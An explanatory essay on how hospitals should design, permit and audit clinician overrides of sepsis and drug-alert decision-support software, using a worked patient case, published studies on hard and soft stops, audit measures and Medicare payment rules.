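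Suppose an ambulance brings in a 70-kilogram woman with a blood pressure of 84/50. Her standard fluid dose would be 2,100 mL. At 14:05, COMPOSER or a similar model classifies her case as similar to its training data and flags probable sepsis. The software calls a team huddle and prompts the nurse to draw blood for lactate and cultures, while the pharmacy prepares an antibiotic.

The patient's records are at another hospital, so the precondition check returns "unknown" and the fluid order stays on hold. The nurse sees a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and enters it. A physician arrives at 14:12, three minutes before the software would have called a second one. She hears no crackles in the patient's lungs and suspects that the catheter is infected. She orders the antibiotic at once and 250 mL of fluid over 15 minutes, and records the volume and her reason for choosing it.

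At 14:30 the woman's blood pressure has barely changed, but raising her legs makes her heart pump more blood. The physician gives another 250 mL and records that too. By 14:50 her pressure is still low and the nurse hears faint crackles, so they stop the fluid after 500 mL, about a quarter of the standard dose. The physician starts norepinephrine through a vein in her arm. The SCCM guideline strongly recommends this drug over dopamine, which the physician in Hart's story chose, and suggests starting it through a vein like this one instead of waiting for a line into a large central vein. The physician also asks the kidney team to have a dialysis machine ready in case the woman's breathing gets worse.

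With the volumes and reasons in the chart, the case should pass SEP-1's fluid step. If the woman had instead been vomiting for two days, and her blood pressure had risen with each dose while her lungs stayed clear, the same process would have let the physician keep giving fluid.

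## How should an override work, and how can it be checked?

An override is quick when the person who notices a problem is also allowed to stop the treatment. At a hospital bedside, the person who notices often lacks that authority, as in Adam Hart's case. Hospitals therefore have to decide in advance what each staff member may do when staff disagree.

### Who may stop, and who may only pause

Pausing a step should take less authority than cancelling it, because a mistaken pause does less damage. In New York's data, a delay of about five hours in the first tests and antibiotics was associated with about 3 more deaths per 100 patients. If the delay caused all of those deaths and the risk rose evenly, a ten-minute pause would cost:

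3 deaths / 30 ten-minute periods = 0.1 per 100 patients, or 1 per 1,000

The link between delay and death was even weaker for fluid. Given the risk from delay, nobody should pause treatment for every flagged patient, but a nurse who sees a dialysis catheter has more than enough reason to pause it.

Any clinician at the bedside should be able to pause a step, and a physician or another prescriber should decide within minutes whether to cancel, change or resume it. A senior colleague who wants to proceed despite the objection should first examine the patient and then sign the order themselves. In Hart's account, the charge nurse simply repeated her order. If the nurse and the physician still disagree, a second physician from outside the team can decide. These rules are based on argument, because researchers have mostly studied the alerts and not the chain of command around them.

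Staff also need to know which overrides are allowed. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of the locked cabinets that dispense drugs on hospital wards, cites research linking frequent overrides by nurses to confusion about which ones the hospital permitted. It also describes a proposal to require a stated reason for override access, so that administrators can see why nurses need it.

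Many systems don't distinguish a pause from a refusal. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, they gave as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those clinicians had put off the decision, so a manager who read all 742 overrides as disagreements with the advice would be badly misled.

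Clinicians should give a short, checkable reason when they override, such as "dialysis catheter", and add a fuller note later. People will enter anything if they have to write more in an emergency, but an auditor has little to check if no reason is required. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff overrode 95% of drug alerts, and 37.7% had no recorded reason.

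Finally, the person who refuses to follow the protocol needs protection. A hospital can promise not to discipline anyone for pausing in good faith, even if the pause turns out to be wrong, and can let someone outside the nurse's line of management handle complaints. It should also review cases in which staff followed the protocol when they should have stopped, so that managers don't question only those who departed from it.

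### How hard should the software resist?

Software can make an override easy or nearly impossible. A soft stop lets the clinician continue after acknowledging the alert or giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order unless somebody else lifts the block. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines alerts between these two levels at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan.

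The best-known warning about hard stops comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial, which they had published with colleagues a year earlier, in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*. It tested a block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who had prescribed both drugs, as usual. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they used the second method only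 seven times.

The block changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group such an obviously useful alert. After six months, the board stopped the trial to protect patients in the group with the alert. One patient had waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient had not received it preventively. Two others had gone without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could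 have caused.

The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so the four who had treatment delayed or left out were about one in 13. The researchers did not measure how much bleeding the alert prevented, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Its main measure could even hide the problem, because it counted a clinician giving up on a drug the patient needed as a success. Writing an exception into the rule was not enough, because the alert named urgent need for the antibiotic as an exception and told clinicians whom to call, yet patients who needed the antibiotic still did not get it on time.

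Later reviews have the same gap. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Three favoured hard stops, but none of the four compared how many patients each kind harmed. Some clinicians avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a hard stop. A false entry is worse than an open override because other clinicians and software will rely on it.

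*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of all kinds of alerts. Prescribing improved in 58, but at most 11 measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies had shortcomings in quality. Prescribing improved in all four studies that used only passive alerts, which appear on the screen and need no response. None of the four was randomised, but they suggest that software doesn't always have to interrupt prescribers to be useful.

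A hard stop makes most sense when the blocked action is nearly always wrong and a delay is harmless. Withholding fluid from a patient with sepsis is sometimes right, and a delay in doing so can cause harm. Requiring a supervisor's approval before a nurse can pause the fluid would therefore be a poor use of a hard stop.

### Are most overrides right?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate varied greatly by type of alert. For drug allergies, it was at least 63% in every study that measured it, while for interactions between drugs it ranged from 0% to 95%.

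Unwarranted overrides are also more dangerous. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and found 81.6% appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. Because appropriate overrides were so much more common, though, they still preceded a large share of the injuries:

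Inappropriate: 450 overrides × 16.5% ≈ 74

Appropriate: 1,998 overrides × 2.74% ≈ 55

A bad outcome is weak evidence that an override was a mistake. Reviewers should judge the decision by what the clinician could have known at the time, preferably without knowing how the patient did.

### What an audit should count

An audit of overrides needs two measures. A true exception is a flagged case in which the action, or one step of it, should not go ahead.

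Share of exceptions caught = warranted overrides / all true exceptions

Share of overrides warranted = warranted overrides / all overrides

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 flags, 150 of them true exceptions. Staff override 90 times, and 60 of those overrides (67%) are warranted, so they catch 60 of the 150 exceptions (40%). The table compares this hospital (A) with two others that have the same number of flags and overrides.

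| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| True exceptions | 150 | 150 | 65 |
| Warranted overrides | 60 | 15 | 60 |
| Share of exceptions caught | 40% | 10% | 92% |
| Share of overrides warranted | 67% | 17% | 67% |

The override rate is the same in all three, although most overrides at B are wrong and staff at C miss almost no exceptions. Reading every override would show the errors at B, but it could not distinguish A from C. Those two differ in the cases nobody overrode, where staff at A missed 90 exceptions and staff at C missed five.

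Automation bias can cause people to miss many exceptions. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* describes an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which medical students used a simulated prescribing system. Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut their errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. An auditor who checks only overrides would miss the cases where a student followed an incorrect alert.

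At hospital A, reviewers don't have to read all 910 cases that went ahead. A random sample of 100 would contain about 10 missed exceptions, enough to put the share caught somewhere between roughly 30% and 60%. They can do better by reading more of the charts where exceptions are likely. Suppose 160 of the 910 patients have kidney or heart failure on file. The reviewers read all 160 and find 70 missed exceptions. They then read a random 75 of the other 750 charts and find 2. Each of those 75 charts stands for ten, so the estimate is:

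70 + (2 × 10) = 90 missed exceptions

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, checked both kinds of case at an emergency department in Seoul. Of 382 drug alerts, physicians rightly overrode 340, wrongly overrode 15, rightly followed 13 and wrongly followed 8, while 6 could not be judged. Excluding those 6, physicians caught 340 of 348 exceptions (98%), and 340 of their 355 overrides (96%) were warranted. Both rates are high, but physicians also overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that were right. When most flags are wrong, an audit should also count the correct actions that staff stopped by mistake. At hospital A that would be 30 of 850, or 3.5%.

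The Seoul figures are not typical, because the researchers chose alerts that physicians often overrode, and the software did not require a response. But the study also shows that computer logs can overstate how often physicians follow alerts. The logs counted 182 alerts as followed, but reviewers who read the charts found that in at least 155 of those cases the physician prescribed the same thing within 48 hours.

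Reviewers must also agree on what counts as an exception. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a good procedure. A researcher judged 300 overrides against written criteria, an attending physician checked each one, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. The reviewers did not know how often any particular prescriber overrode alerts. Their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Seoul, agreement on the physicians' responses was only 0.28. Agreement on sepsis fluids will probably be low too, because experts dispute the dose. An audit should therefore report contested cases separately.

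Few researchers measure whether overrides are appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Ten reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

### When the same exception keeps coming back

If reviewers keep finding the same warranted exception, the hospital should change the rule so that staff no longer have to catch it. For instance, if 35 of hospital A's 60 warranted overrides concerned dialysis, the hospital could add dialysis to its precondition check. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) applies the same idea to allergy alerts, identifying false ones from records that the patient has tolerated the drug.

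Frequent overrides are a reason to investigate a rule, but they don't show what is wrong with it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes such an investigation at Mayo Clinic, where eleven of about 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff looked for the causes. One alert about suicidal thoughts relied on old problem-list entries, such as depression, instead of the patient's reason for admission. Another prompted physicians to verify a patient's medicines before the pharmacists had done their part, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. The panel found that several others existed to satisfy regulators, which makes them harder to remove.

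A hospital can find some of these faults before launch by running invented patients through the system. For the sepsis fluid step, the cases might include:

| Constructed case | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Heart failure on file, but three days of vomiting | A physician can release the fluid without further approval |
| A nurse pauses the fluid and the first physician does not answer | The software calls a second physician, and the fluid does not start by itself |
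| A physician cancels the fluid, then the score crosses the threshold again | The order does not reappear |
| A nurse pauses antibiotics in probable septic shock without a medical reason | A physician reviews the pause within minutes and resumes treatment |

Staff should rehearse these cases on the real phones and at night, because the exception route for the Philadelphia alert should have worked as written. Even a perfect result is limited evidence, since a route that fails one time in 20 has about a 5% chance of passing 60 rehearsals in a row.

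Testing also can't show how often real patients will trigger the rule needlessly. In Erlangen, Germany, a team from several professions had checked and adjusted a drug-alert system before introducing it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) then reviewed 647 of the system's alerts in use. The content was correct in 535, but only 105 mattered for the patient. For example, an alert may correctly warn that two drugs can raise potassium even though the patient's potassium is normal. Mayo Clinic asks whoever proposed a new alert to report on its value within three months, which is a sensible complement to testing.

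### What the hospital is paid for

Paying for completed bundles already gives managers a reason to discourage exceptions, but setting a target for the override rate would be worse. If hospital A told staff to override no more than 5% of flags, they could catch at most 50 of the 150 exceptions, even if every override were correct.

Paying for patients' outcomes avoids this, because a hospital gains nothing from giving a harmful dose. In December 2025, Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patients' charity, listed three sepsis measures that Medicare was considering: a score for how a hospital organises its sepsis programme, a death rate adjusted for patients' risk, and readmission within 30 days. The charity supported all three but wanted to keep SEP-1 as well, arguing that outcomes depend on what happens in the first hours.

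Medicare adopted only the readmission measure. Hospitals will get confidential reports for two years before the measure affects payment in fiscal year 2030, according to CMS's summary of the rule issued on 31 July, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). CMS estimates that the penalties will total between $0 and $170 million, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

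Readmission is a poor test of whether staff made the right exceptions. Fluid overload usually harms patients during the first stay. Patients who die in hospital can't be readmitted, so a hospital where more frail patients died could even have a lower readmission rate.

A death rate would be closer to what matters, but it would need good risk adjustment. Suppose 30% of sepsis patients with kidney failure die and 12% of the others, at every hospital. A hospital where patients with kidney failure make up 5% of sepsis cases will have a death rate of 12.9%, and one where they make up 25% will have a rate of 16.5%, although the care is equally good. Adjustment based on billing records can correct for kidney failure, but not for much of the complexity that Rhee's chart review found. If the adjustment is too weak, hospitals will lose money for taking the hardest cases.

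Chance can also hide the harm a rule causes. A hospital that treats 200 sepsis patients a year and expects 15% of them to die should see about 30 deaths, but the number could be anywhere from 20 to 40 in an ordinary year. If a rigid fluid rule killed two more patients each year, the increase would be too small to notice in the death rate. Reviewers reading a sample of charts might well find those two deaths, particularly if they started with patients who had kidney or heart failure and received the full dose.
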